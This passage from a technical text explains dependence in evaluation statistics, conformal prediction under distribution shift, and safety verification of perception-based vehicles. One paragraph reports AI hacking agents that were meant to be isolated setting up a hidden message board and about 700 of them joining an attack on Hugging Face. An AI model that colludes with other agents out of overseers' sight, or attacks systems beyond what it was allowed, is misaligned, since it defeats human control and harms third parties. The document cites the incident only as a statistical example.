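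Adding questions about the same 50 passages hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/ρ, or 167. Adding another 50 passages with 20 questions each doubles the effective sample size to 299.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for dependence within groups without a separate estimate of ρ. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the differences within each group, squares the group totals and sums the squares. The analyst then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of questions to get the standard error. Scores within a group can depend on one another in any way, but the groups must be independent.

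Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column follows from the ratios.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

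DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but a much smaller effective sample size.

Dependence is more extreme in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests language models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions generated from each rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule is about 0.9, so the benchmark provides only about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the error bar from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, too wide to separate three leading models whose scores lie within a point of each other.

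Repeating the same question adds even less information. *GYROval* (2026) ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each, with settings that made the answers nearly identical. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an answer by the same language model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Repetition is more useful when answers vary. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts from four models. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

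Dependence often matters less when an analyst compares two models on the same questions, because a question that is hard for both has little effect on the difference between their scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, and found a median correlation of 0.001 between score differences within a subject. But the subjects average about 859 questions each, so even this correlation nearly doubles the variance. For one pair, whose gap came mainly from a few subjects, dependence multiplied the variance by 31.5.

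### When there are too few groups

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school problem from one template. Every evaluation had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
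|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about the same width while the true spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, a bootstrap version of clustered standard errors, improved the intervals but did not fully correct them with ten templates. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem fail in small evaluations.

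Qiu repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The typical correlation within a repository was only about 0.034. Even so, with 40 tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage. With one repository the coverage was zero, because a single repository contains no information about differences between repositories.

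That information has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier evaluations. Qiu estimated ρ from separate data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to 93% to 98% on the GSM-Symbolic sets with repeated templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. But for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was only 76% with ten templates. The correlation also varies between models, so an estimate from one model may not suit another.

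### Clean records and copies of one system

Dependence also weakens the evidence from a record with no failures. For 1,000 clean tests in 50 groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within groups, replacing 1,000 with the effective sample size of 149 raises the zero-failure bound at 99% confidence from 0.46% to 3.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this substitution is only a rough rule, because the design effect describes variances and not the probability of a clean record. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. For the same tests, that model gives a bound of 1.6%.

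A test record with no failures can't be used to estimate how strongly failures cluster. A tester can avoid guessing by using a bound that depends only on the number of groups. If every test has failure probability p and the groups are independent, the chance that every test in a group passes is at most 1 − p, however the tests within it depend on one another. Fifty groups with no failures therefore give an upper bound on p of 9.2%, which is 20 times the bound if all the tests were independent.

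Kaur also argues that when an expert attacks a model with a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, the whole campaign is one trial. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures by AI developers, and none reported enough about dependence for readers to interpret its failure rates.

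Even copies of a system that start separately may not stay independent. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had set up in a shared software repository. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

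The 1,200 agents shared information and assigned one another work, so they were not independent trials. Treating them as independent would give an estimated 58% chance of joining the attack, with a meaningless error bar of ±2.8 points. If OpenAI had repeated the whole evaluation, perhaps no agent would have started an attack, or perhaps many more would have joined. For estimating how often such an attack occurs, the evaluation is closer to one trial than to 1,200. The 58% also leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board.

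Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. If these errors were independent, combining the 15 models would reduce them by a factor of 3.9, but the actual reduction was negligible.

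### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one, without assuming any particular error distribution. For the distance network, the simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the network and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Collect n calibration images that played no part in the training, and record the size of each error, R₁, …, R_n.
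3. Choose the permitted miss rate α and compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Let q be the k-th smallest of the recorded errors, and report each new prediction as the estimate plus or minus q.

With 19 calibration images and α = 10%, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the three largest errors are 0.9, 1.1 and 4.0 metres, q is the second largest, 1.1 metres. An estimate of 30 metres then becomes an interval from 28.9 to 31.1 metres.

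The proof uses only ranks. If the new error is exchangeable with the 19 recorded ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds q only if it has one of the top two ranks, so the interval contains the true distance with probability at least 90%. The size of the largest recorded error doesn't matter. If it were 400 metres instead of 4, q would still be 1.1 metres.

The method doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to rule out rare failures. If k is greater than n, the bound is infinite, so guaranteeing a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about a billion calibration images. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 independent images, about one set in twelve gives a bound that covers less than 80% of new cases.

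### Wide bounds and invalid bounds

Heavy-tailed errors can widen the bound without reducing its coverage. The table gives the value that q approaches for the distance network as the calibration set grows.

| Error distribution | 90% coverage | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.3 m | 1.6 m |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, standard deviation 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 1.7 m | 3.7 m |
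| Cauchy, scale 0.5 m | 3.2 m | 32 m | 318 m |

The bound is correct, but a distance estimate that could be wrong by 318 metres is useless to a driver. The bound limits how often an error exceeds q, but not by how much.

If exchangeability fails, the bound can be wrong. Suppose an engineer calibrates with a clean lens and normal errors, which gives a 90% bound of 0.82 metres. Dirt then triples the standard deviation to 1.5 metres, and the same bound covers only 42% of errors. The errors are normal both before and after the change, so a test for heavy tails would not reveal the problem. Adding a million calibration images from the clean lens would not fix it either.

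Grouped data can break exchangeability too. If the engineer has 1,000 images from 50 test campaigns and wants a bound for the next campaign, the old images are not exchangeable with the new ones, because images from the same campaign resemble one another. Choosing one image at random from each old campaign solves this if the campaigns are exchangeable, but it leaves only 50 calibration images, which is enough for at most 98% coverage.

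### How average coverage hides failures

A bound can have 90% coverage overall and still fail badly for some cases. If coverage is 94% on daylight images, which make up 95% of the data, and 14% on night images, which make up the rest, the average is exactly 90%. Exchangeability holds, so the guarantee is met, but a driver at night gets almost no protection. An engineer who knows which images show night scenes can calibrate on them separately, but can't do this for an unrecorded condition, such as dirt on the lens.

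Failures can also cluster in time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a target coverage of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2%. Most of the shortfall came during a long period in the middle, when the transfers were harder to predict. Shuffling the same data raised coverage to 89.9%, which confirms that the change over time was responsible.

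Much larger losses of coverage are possible. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied prediction tasks disrupted by COVID-19. In the tasks where coverage collapsed, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after the change ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, where 1 means no overlap.

### When the shift is known

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to correct for a known change in the distribution of inputs. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the probability of its input where the system is used, divided by the probability of that input in the calibration data. The bound is then a weighted quantile that includes a weight for the new case. In an experiment on noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%, coverage was 90.2% without a shift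 and 82.2% with one. Using the correct weights under the shift raised coverage to 90.8%.

The weights reduce the effective sample size to approximately (Σw)²/Σw², by a common rule of thumb. For example, if 90 of 100 calibration images show daylight but half of all driving is at night, each night image gets nine times the weight of a daylight image, and the effective sample size is about 36. If the calibration set has no night images, reweighting cannot correct for the shift.

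The method also requires the distribution of errors for any given input to stay the same. Dirt that the engineer can't identify from the input breaks this condition, because it changes the errors without changing anything the weights depend on. The engineer must also know the weights or estimate them accurately, which is difficult for images with thousands of pixels.

### When only the size of the shift is known

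*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage falls by at most r if the new distribution is within total variation distance r of the calibration distribution. A shift of 1% therefore reduces guaranteed coverage from 90% to 89%. A loss of one percentage point is often tolerable, but not if the permitted miss rate is one in a million.

Barber and colleagues proved a more general bound that applies to any data, even dependent data. For each calibration case i, let d_i be the total variation distance between the distribution of the full data sequence and its distribution after case i and the new case trade places. If the analyst gives case i a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, the lost coverage is at most

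Σ w_i·d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is 0 and the weights cause no loss of coverage. If the data drift, the analyst can give recent cases more weight. Suppose there are 1,000 independent cases and the total variation distance from the new case grows by at most 0.0001 with each step back in time. The bound on lost coverage is 10 percentage points with equal weights and at most 2 points with weights that shrink by 1% per step into the past. On the electricity data, weights of this kind raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider.

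The analyst usually can't compute d_i from the data, so the bound is useful only with outside knowledge of how fast conditions change. After a sudden change, the bound may not rule out a total loss of coverage until enough new cases arrive.

An engineer can also widen the bound in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026), citing Cauchois and colleagues (2024) and Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), describes robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the quantile to guarantee coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. For example, the engineer could allow for every error of the distance network growing by 0.2 metres and for 5% of cases changing arbitrarily. To keep 90% coverage, the engineer would take the 95% quantile of the old errors and add 0.2 metres. With normal errors, this raises the bound from 0.82 to 1.18 metres. But if dirt triples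 the standard deviation, the shift exceeds the allowance, and the wider bound covers only 57% of errors.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found the same pattern on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as blur. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below its 90% target. The robust versions did better, but all of them got worse as the damage increased. Allowing for a larger shift in the data helps, but it makes the list of possible labels for each picture longer.

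Unlabelled data from the new environment can also help. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on new images, using the classifier's predictions as labels. The guarantee depends on the classifier's loss on the original data and on a bound on how far the images of each class have shifted. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered some of the lost coverage but gave longer lists of labels.

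### When the outcomes arrive one by one

If the true answer becomes available after each prediction, the bound can adapt to an unknown shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α in the quantile calculation with a value α_t that changes after each step t:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.0005. If α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so α_t rises again. This keeps α_t bounded, so after T steps the share of misses differs from 0.1 by at most about 181/T for any sequence of data.

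This guarantee is weak at first, still allowing a miss rate of 28% after 1,000 steps and taking about 18,000 steps to come within one percentage point of the target. In practice the method can adapt faster. Gibbs and Candès found that a fixed α failed to cover swings in the stock price of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed near 90% coverage over two-year periods.

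The guarantee is an average over time, so it doesn't show whether any particular interval is reliable. A program could get the right long-run miss rate by returning an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. The method also adjusts its intervals in response to misses, which is acceptable for stock prices but not where a single miss can kill someone, as it could in the car. Applying the method to the distance network would also require a second sensor to measure the true distance after each estimate.

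Acting on a bound can change the distribution. A car that brakes earlier because its bound has widened will encounter different traffic situations from those in its calibration data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating safety margins can therefore invalidate the guarantee, and adds an allowance for the shift.

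## Controllers with imperfect sensing and unknown disturbances

One bad sensor reading rarely causes an accident, because a controller takes many readings a second. The risk depends on how errors cluster in time, which an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose a car's vision system misses an obstacle in 1% of frames, and the car crashes only if the system misses it in all five frames in which the car could still brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, per approach.

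Now suppose that glare affects 1% of runs and nobody records it. The system misses 90% of frames in those runs and 0.1% in all others. The average miss rate is still 1%:

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01.

But the probability of a crash is

0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.001⁵ ≈ 0.006.

This is about 0.6%, or 59 million times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from runs with glare.

The glare is a case of partial observability, but its effect shows in the order of the frames. After one miss, the probability of another on the next frame is 81%. This pattern is lost when the frames are in random order, even with a million of them. Letting the miss rate depend on whether the system missed the previous frame gives a crash probability of 0.43%, which is close to the true value. Counting crashes over whole approaches also works, because 1,000 approaches would include about six crashes and would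 include none only 0.3% of the time. Neither method helps if the test runs contain no glare, which happens 37% of the time with 100 runs.

### Replacing the camera with a table

A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state in a system described by states and transition probabilities. It can't handle camera images or a large network directly, so verifiers replace both with a table, which makes the computation independent of the network's size. For each state of the vehicle, the table lists the probability of each output the network might give, estimated from labelled images.

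*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies this to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from a picture. The paper divides the aircraft's possible situations into 15 combinations of five positions and three headings, plus an error state for being more than 8 metres off the centreline or turned by more than 35 degrees. At each step the model draws an estimate from the table, applies the controller's response and moves the aircraft.

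TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues built a separate table for each lighting condition. They computed the probability of reaching the error state within 40 steps. They assumed that the aircraft starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability, and assigned the remaining probability to the worst possible starting states.

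| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled row uses a single table for all images, which amounts to drawing the light afresh at every step. Its figure is fairly close to the 29% average that would result if half of all runs were bright throughout and half were dark. But it is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one. The pooled figure is a much better average here than in the glare example because dark images are common and the pooled model can fail without a long sequence of rare errors.

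Watson and colleagues state in their conclusion that the tables assume the light and the current state fully determine the distribution of the network's estimates. The model also draws each step's estimate independently. When a real camera captures nearly the same stretch of taxiway twice, the network will probably make the same mistake twice. In the dark images, TaxiNet classified a centred, straight aircraft as turned to one side in 621 cases and correctly in 499. If such errors persist for several steps, the controller keeps steering the same way, and independent draws can underestimate how far the aircraft drifts.

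The method can handle known conditions that occur in an unknown order. Suppose that, for any starting distribution within a suitable range, a 20-step stretch in any light fails with probability at most ε, and that the distribution of surviving aircraft stays within that range. Then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For TaxiNet in changing light, ε is 0.306, so the bound for five stretches is 84%, which is too high to be useful for this aircraft. The rule requires no weather forecast, but someone must have identified and labelled every relevant condition. If some of the bright images contain unlabelled glare, the bright table averages over it, and a table with a 1% miss rate again gives a crash probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for the car in the first example.

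### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A table estimated from data has two further errors. The sample is finite, and the network's performance varies within each state, since "20 to 25 metres from the obstacle" covers many distances. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, published in March of that year, replace each probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both:

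1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. For 95% confidence in the whole table, 20 bins need 99.75% confidence each.
3. Fit a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) to all the data, and widen each interval on both sides by the amount that the curve changes across the bin.

The model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety that any values in the intervals allow.

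The third step has a large effect. In the synthetic test, the true detection rate falls from 82% at 20 metres to 73% at 25 metres, so a 5-metre bin over that range needs an extra allowance of nearly 9 percentage points on each side. A 10-metre bin starting at 20 metres needs 20 points. Narrower bins need a smaller allowance but contain less data, which widens the Clopper-Pearson intervals.

Cleaveland and colleagues also tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the table from 181,000 frames, collected in 500 runs at 6 metres per second. In another 500 runs, starting at 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the obstacle, the car crashed 330 times. The intervals from the full method contained the measured safety rate, including its error bar, at every bin width they tried. Without the third step,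 the intervals were correct only for narrow bins, and a table of single estimates never gave a correct result.

A system that crashes in two-thirds of its runs is a weak test of predictions for rare accidents. The guarantee also assumes that the logistic curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection rate does. A reflection that blinds the detector only between 31 and 32 metres would break this assumption, because a smooth curve fitted to all distances would barely show the drop in detection.

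The analysis ignores dependence between frames in two places. First, each run contributes roughly nine frames to a 5-metre bin, and the Clopper-Pearson formula treats them as independent. If all nine always agreed, the interval would be about three times too narrow. Second, the model draws each detection independently once the distance is fixed. In the glare example, a large sample might give an interval of 0.9% to 1.1% for the miss rate, and the worst-case probability of five misses would be only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The upper end of the interval would have to reach 36% to give the true crash risk, and no amount of data on the average miss rate would raise it that far.

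### Error bounds for whole runs

Treating each run as a single observation allows for dependence within the run. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) do this in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, using conformal prediction, which bounds a new error by ranking past ones. They divide a vehicle's states into regions and record each run's largest perception error in each region. Errors within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the method uses only the largest. The runs must be independent, come from the same distribution, and be collected with the controller in use.

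Splitting a total allowance of 5% equally among seven regions gives each region 0.71%. For 1,500 calibration runs, the error bound in a region that every run visits is the tenth-largest of the recorded maxima. Adding up the allowances shows that a new run stays within all seven bounds with probability at least 95%. A second program then uses the known equations of motion to compute every state the vehicle could reach if its perception errors stay within the bounds. This step requires no further probabilistic argument.

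Using regions helps because errors are often much larger in some places than in others, and a single bound would have to fit the worst place. Waite and colleagues tested the method in February 2025 on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must build up speed by rolling back and forth between two hills. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, while the controller received the true speed. With seven regions, the range of possible positions was never wider than 0.115, on a track 1.8 units long. An earlier method, which lets the bound vary with time instead of position, gave a maximum width of 0.225, but the new method took about five times as long to compute.

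In December, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, let the allowance differ between regions and merged similar branches of the computation. They also tuned the time-based method better, which brought its maximum width down to 0.177. That reduces the advantage on Mountain Car from about half to about a third. On a simulated racing car one-tenth of full size, which senses the walls with a laser scanner, the difference was small:

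| Racing car, 50 steps | Regions | Best time-based result |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Guaranteed distance from the wall | 21.1 cm | 20.0 cm |

The best figures in each column come from different settings. The region method achieved slightly better results, and its bounds also held more often, in about 97% of test runs compared with about 95% for the time-based bounds.

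As in the earlier example of day and night images, the guarantee is only an average. If glare affects 1% of runs, all of those runs could exceed the bounds and still fit within the 5% allowance. The method also doesn't account for conditions that never occur in the calibration runs, or for conditions that many of those runs share, such as the weather if an engineer records all 1,500 in the same week. The blur experiment by Waite and colleagues doesn't test a change between calibration and use, because they used blurred images for both. They present it as a test of unfamiliar noise, but the blur was unfamiliar only to the network, which they had trained on sharp images.

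### Barrier certificates

Wind, bumps and slippery roads disturb the vehicle itself, and small pushes can add up over many steps. A barrier certificate limits the resulting risk without simulating every path. It is a function h of the vehicle's state that satisfies three conditions:

- h is never negative.
- h is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of h after one step is at most its current value plus a constant λ.

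The probability of leaving the safe set within k steps is then at most h(x₀) + kλ, where x₀ is the starting state. To prove this, we stop the process as soon as it leaves the safe set. The expected value of h after k steps is at most h(x₀) + kλ, and h is at least 1 on every path that has left the set. By Markov's inequality, the probability of having left is at most that expected value.

As an example, let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane. At each step the steering halves x and a random push d moves the car:

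x_{t+1} = 0.5·x_t + d_t.

The pushes are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the car is safe while |x| is at most 2. For h(x) = x²/4, the expected change over one step is (0.04 − 0.75x²)/4, which is at most 0.01. A car starting from the centre therefore has at most a 10% probability of leaving the lane within ten steps.

This calculation uses only the variance of the pushes, so it holds for normal and Student-t pushes alike. But 10% is a poor guarantee, and a lower bound requires a barrier that rises more steeply towards the edge of the lane. Whether the expectation exists then depends on the tail:

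| Barrier h(x) | Ten-step bound, normal pushes | Ten-step bound, Student-t pushes, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| x²/4 | 10% | 10% |
| x⁴/16 | 0.36% | None (infinite expectation) |
| cosh(25x)/cosh(50) | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | None (infinite expectation) |

The last barrier grows exponentially (cosh y is the average of e^y and e^(−y)). It fails for every distribution that is heavy-tailed by Wierman's definition, because its expected value is then infinite. With the Student-t pushes, the true risk over ten steps is about 0.42%, nearly all of it from a single push of more than 2 metres. If an analyst wrongly assumed normal pushes, both of the steeper barriers would therefore give bounds below the true risk.

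Limiting the pushes makes the expectation finite but not necessarily small. The bound from x⁴/16 is 6% if the Student-t pushes never exceed 10 metres, and 63% if they never exceed 100 metres. The actual risk hardly differs between these cases, since a push of 3 metres already takes the car out of its lane. The bound rises because the barrier is much larger for a car 100 metres away than for one just over the line.

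A better solution is to cap the barrier at 1. The capped function still satisfies the first two conditions, and its expectation is finite for any distribution, even the Cauchy. But many programs search for polynomial barriers because they can check the conditions on polynomials efficiently, and a capped polynomial is no longer a polynomial.

### Unknown disturbance distributions

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) constructs barriers from M sampled disturbances when their distribution is unknown. It still assumes that the equations of motion are known, that the disturbances are i.i.d. both in the sample and during operation, and that every disturbance lies in a bounded set. The bounded set rules out infinite expectations.

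Their first method avoids expectations altogether. It looks for a function h that is at most zero in every unsafe state the system could reach in one step, and that never shrinks below a fixed fraction γ of its current value under any sampled disturbance. If h is positive at the start, it remains positive as long as new disturbances behave like the sampled ones, and the system stays safe. For a barrier with m adjustable coefficients that enter linearly, they prove that

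M ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples are enough. With confidence 1 − δ, the system then stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k from any state where h is positive. With 15 coefficients, ε = 0.1% and 99% confidence, this takes about 39,000 samples and guarantees 90% safety over 100 steps. A more general argument that also covers barriers with nonlinear coefficients takes about 825,000 samples and guarantees only a single step from a state chosen in advance.

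If later disturbances depend on earlier ones, the guarantee weakens only slightly. The argument for linear coefficients shows that a new disturbance violates the barrier condition at some state with probability at most ε. Adding these probabilities over k steps gives a risk of at most kε, however the disturbances depend on one another, as long as each one on its own has the sampled distribution. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee over 100 steps falls from 90.5% for independent disturbances to 90%. The sampled disturbances must still be independent.

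Heavy tails cause a different problem for this method. If the pushes on the car in the lane example follow a Student-t distribution, about 16 of the 39,000 samples will exceed 2 metres, which is enough to move the car from the centre of its lane to outside it. No barrier can then satisfy the condition for every sample, so the method certifies nothing, even though the true risk per step from the centre is 0.04%, below the permitted 0.1%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives rare tail events the same weight as common disturbances. An analyst could let the program ignore a few samples, but the guarantee would then require more samples.

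Their second method is a barrier certificate of the kind in the lane example, with the average over the samples in place of the expected value. To allow for sampling error, they add a margin τ to the average. For a barrier that is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the required number of samples is

M ≥ (U²/τ²)·(2R + √(2·ln(1/δ)))²,

where U, which is at least 1, limits the size of the weights and R limits the size of the functions over all possible disturbances. With U = 1, τ = 1% and 99% confidence, this is about 495,000 samples for R = 2 and 1.6 billion for R = 200. For a quadratic barrier, R grows with the square of the largest possible disturbance, so a tenfold increase in that limit can be enough to move from the first figure to the second. The bounded set makes the guarantee valid for heavy-looking data, but the price appears in the sample size.

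The margin also limits how small a risk the second method can certify. At the state where h is lowest, the average of h after one step can't be any lower, so λ must be at least τ. With R = 2, certifying a risk of one in a million would take at least 5 × 10¹³ samples.

For general nonlinear systems, the second method guarantees only one step, from a state chosen before the sampling. Wu and colleagues explain that this guarantee doesn't extend to a whole path because the later states are random and the confidence statement doesn't cover all of them together. They prove a k-step version only for systems made up of linear pieces. They also question some earlier work's use of Chebyshev's inequality on a barrier chosen after seeing the samples. The inequality holds for a barrier fixed in advance, but a search over many barriers may pick one that fits the samples by luck.

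### Guarantees with no time limit

If λ is zero, the bound h(x₀) + kλ doesn't grow with k. A non-negative process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it ever reaches 1 by its starting value. A barrier with λ = 0 therefore limits the risk over all future time to h(x₀).

The car in the lane example can't have a useful barrier of this kind. Every step carries some chance of a push that takes it out of the lane, so it will leave eventually. On average, it leaves after about 2,400 steps with Student-t pushes and after more than 10¹⁷ with normal pushes, which is longer than any car would last. The first method of Wu and colleagues can't give a useful guarantee for unlimited time either, because (1 − ε)^k goes to zero as k grows unless ε is zero, which no finite sample can prove.

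An unlimited guarantee is possible if disturbances fade as the system approaches its target. Suppose the random part of the steering is proportional to the distance from the centre:

x_{t+1} = (0.5 + d_t)·x_t.

With h(x) = x²/4, the expected next value of h is (0.25 + σ²)·h(x), where σ² is the variance of d. This is no more than h(x) if σ² is at most 0.75. In that case, a car that starts 0.2 metres from the centre has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving its lane. The analyst needs only an upper limit on the variance of d, not its exact distribution, but by the Bahadur-Savage theorem that limit has to come partly from outside the data.

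If the variance is infinite, a barrier that rises less steeply may still work. With h(x) = |x|/2, the average of |0.5 + d| must be at most 1, which requires a finite mean but not a finite variance. The guarantee for the same starting point is weaker, at 10%.

### Monitoring that stays valid at any stopping time

We can also use Ville's inequality to detect a hidden condition while the system is running. Suppose a second sensor shows, a moment later, whether the vision system missed an obstacle. A monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 50 after each miss and by 0.505 after each detection. If the chance of a miss is always at most 1% given everything that has happened so far, the expected score never rises, because 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.505 is just under 1. The probability that the score ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 0.1%.

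An engineer can check the score after every frame and stop whenever it seems useful, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. The frames also don't have to be independent. The only assumption is about the chance of a miss given the past, and glare violates it. If glare is present from the first frame, two misses in a row raise the score to 2,500 and trigger the alarm.

Glare that starts later is harder to catch. After 100 detections the score is about 10⁻³⁰ and needs 20 misses in a row to reach 1,000, by which time the car has crashed. For runs of up to 1,000 frames, the remedy is to divide the initial score of 1 into 1,000 equal parts and start multiplying one more part at each frame. By the same inequality, the total still has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. Four misses in a row now trigger the alarm no matter when the glare begins, which leaves the car one frame to brake.

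Misses are zeros and ones, so their tails can't cause trouble. To monitor the size of an error instead, an engineer can use the function ψ from Catoni's estimator. The monitor multiplies its score by

exp(ψ(a·(X − μ)) − a²σ²/2)

after each error X, where μ is the mean that the errors should have, σ² is an upper limit on their variance and a is a small constant. The expected score never rises if the mean and variance are as stated, however heavy the tail. Suppose the distance network should have a mean error of zero and a standard deviation of at most half a metre, but it starts to overestimate by 10 centimetres on average. With a = 0.4, the score reaches 1,000 after about 350 readings. A monitor designed for normal errors would need nearly as many. Robustness to heavy tails therefore costs little here.

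### Learning the dynamics from one run

Wu and colleagues take the equations of motion as known, but an engineer often has to estimate them, sometimes from a single recorded run. Suppose the car follows

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + w_t,

where u is the steering command, w is the disturbance, and a and b are unknown. Least squares chooses the values of a and b that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The states in a run are strongly dependent, but this doesn't invalidate the estimate. It is enough that each disturbance has mean zero given everything before it, along with finite variance and a system that doesn't drift away.

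Large disturbances do little damage to the estimate of a. Without steering, the standard error after n steps is approximately √((1 − a²)/n), whatever the variance of w. A huge push distorts one prediction, but the car then returns towards the centre from far away, and its path back provides extra information about a that largely offsets the distortion.

The estimate of b has no such protection, because a push on the car doesn't make the steering commands larger. Suppose a is known and the engineer sets u to +1 or −1 at random. Then the estimate of b is the true value plus the average of n disturbances with random signs, so its error behaves like that of any average of heavy-tailed values.

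Analyses of this problem often assume that the disturbances have p finite moments for some p above 2, meaning that the average of |w|^p is finite. The Fuk-Nagaev inequality, a standard bound on sums, then limits the probability of an error larger than t to the sum of two terms. One shrinks exponentially in n, as it would for normal disturbances. The other is proportional to

1/(n^(p−1)·t^p),

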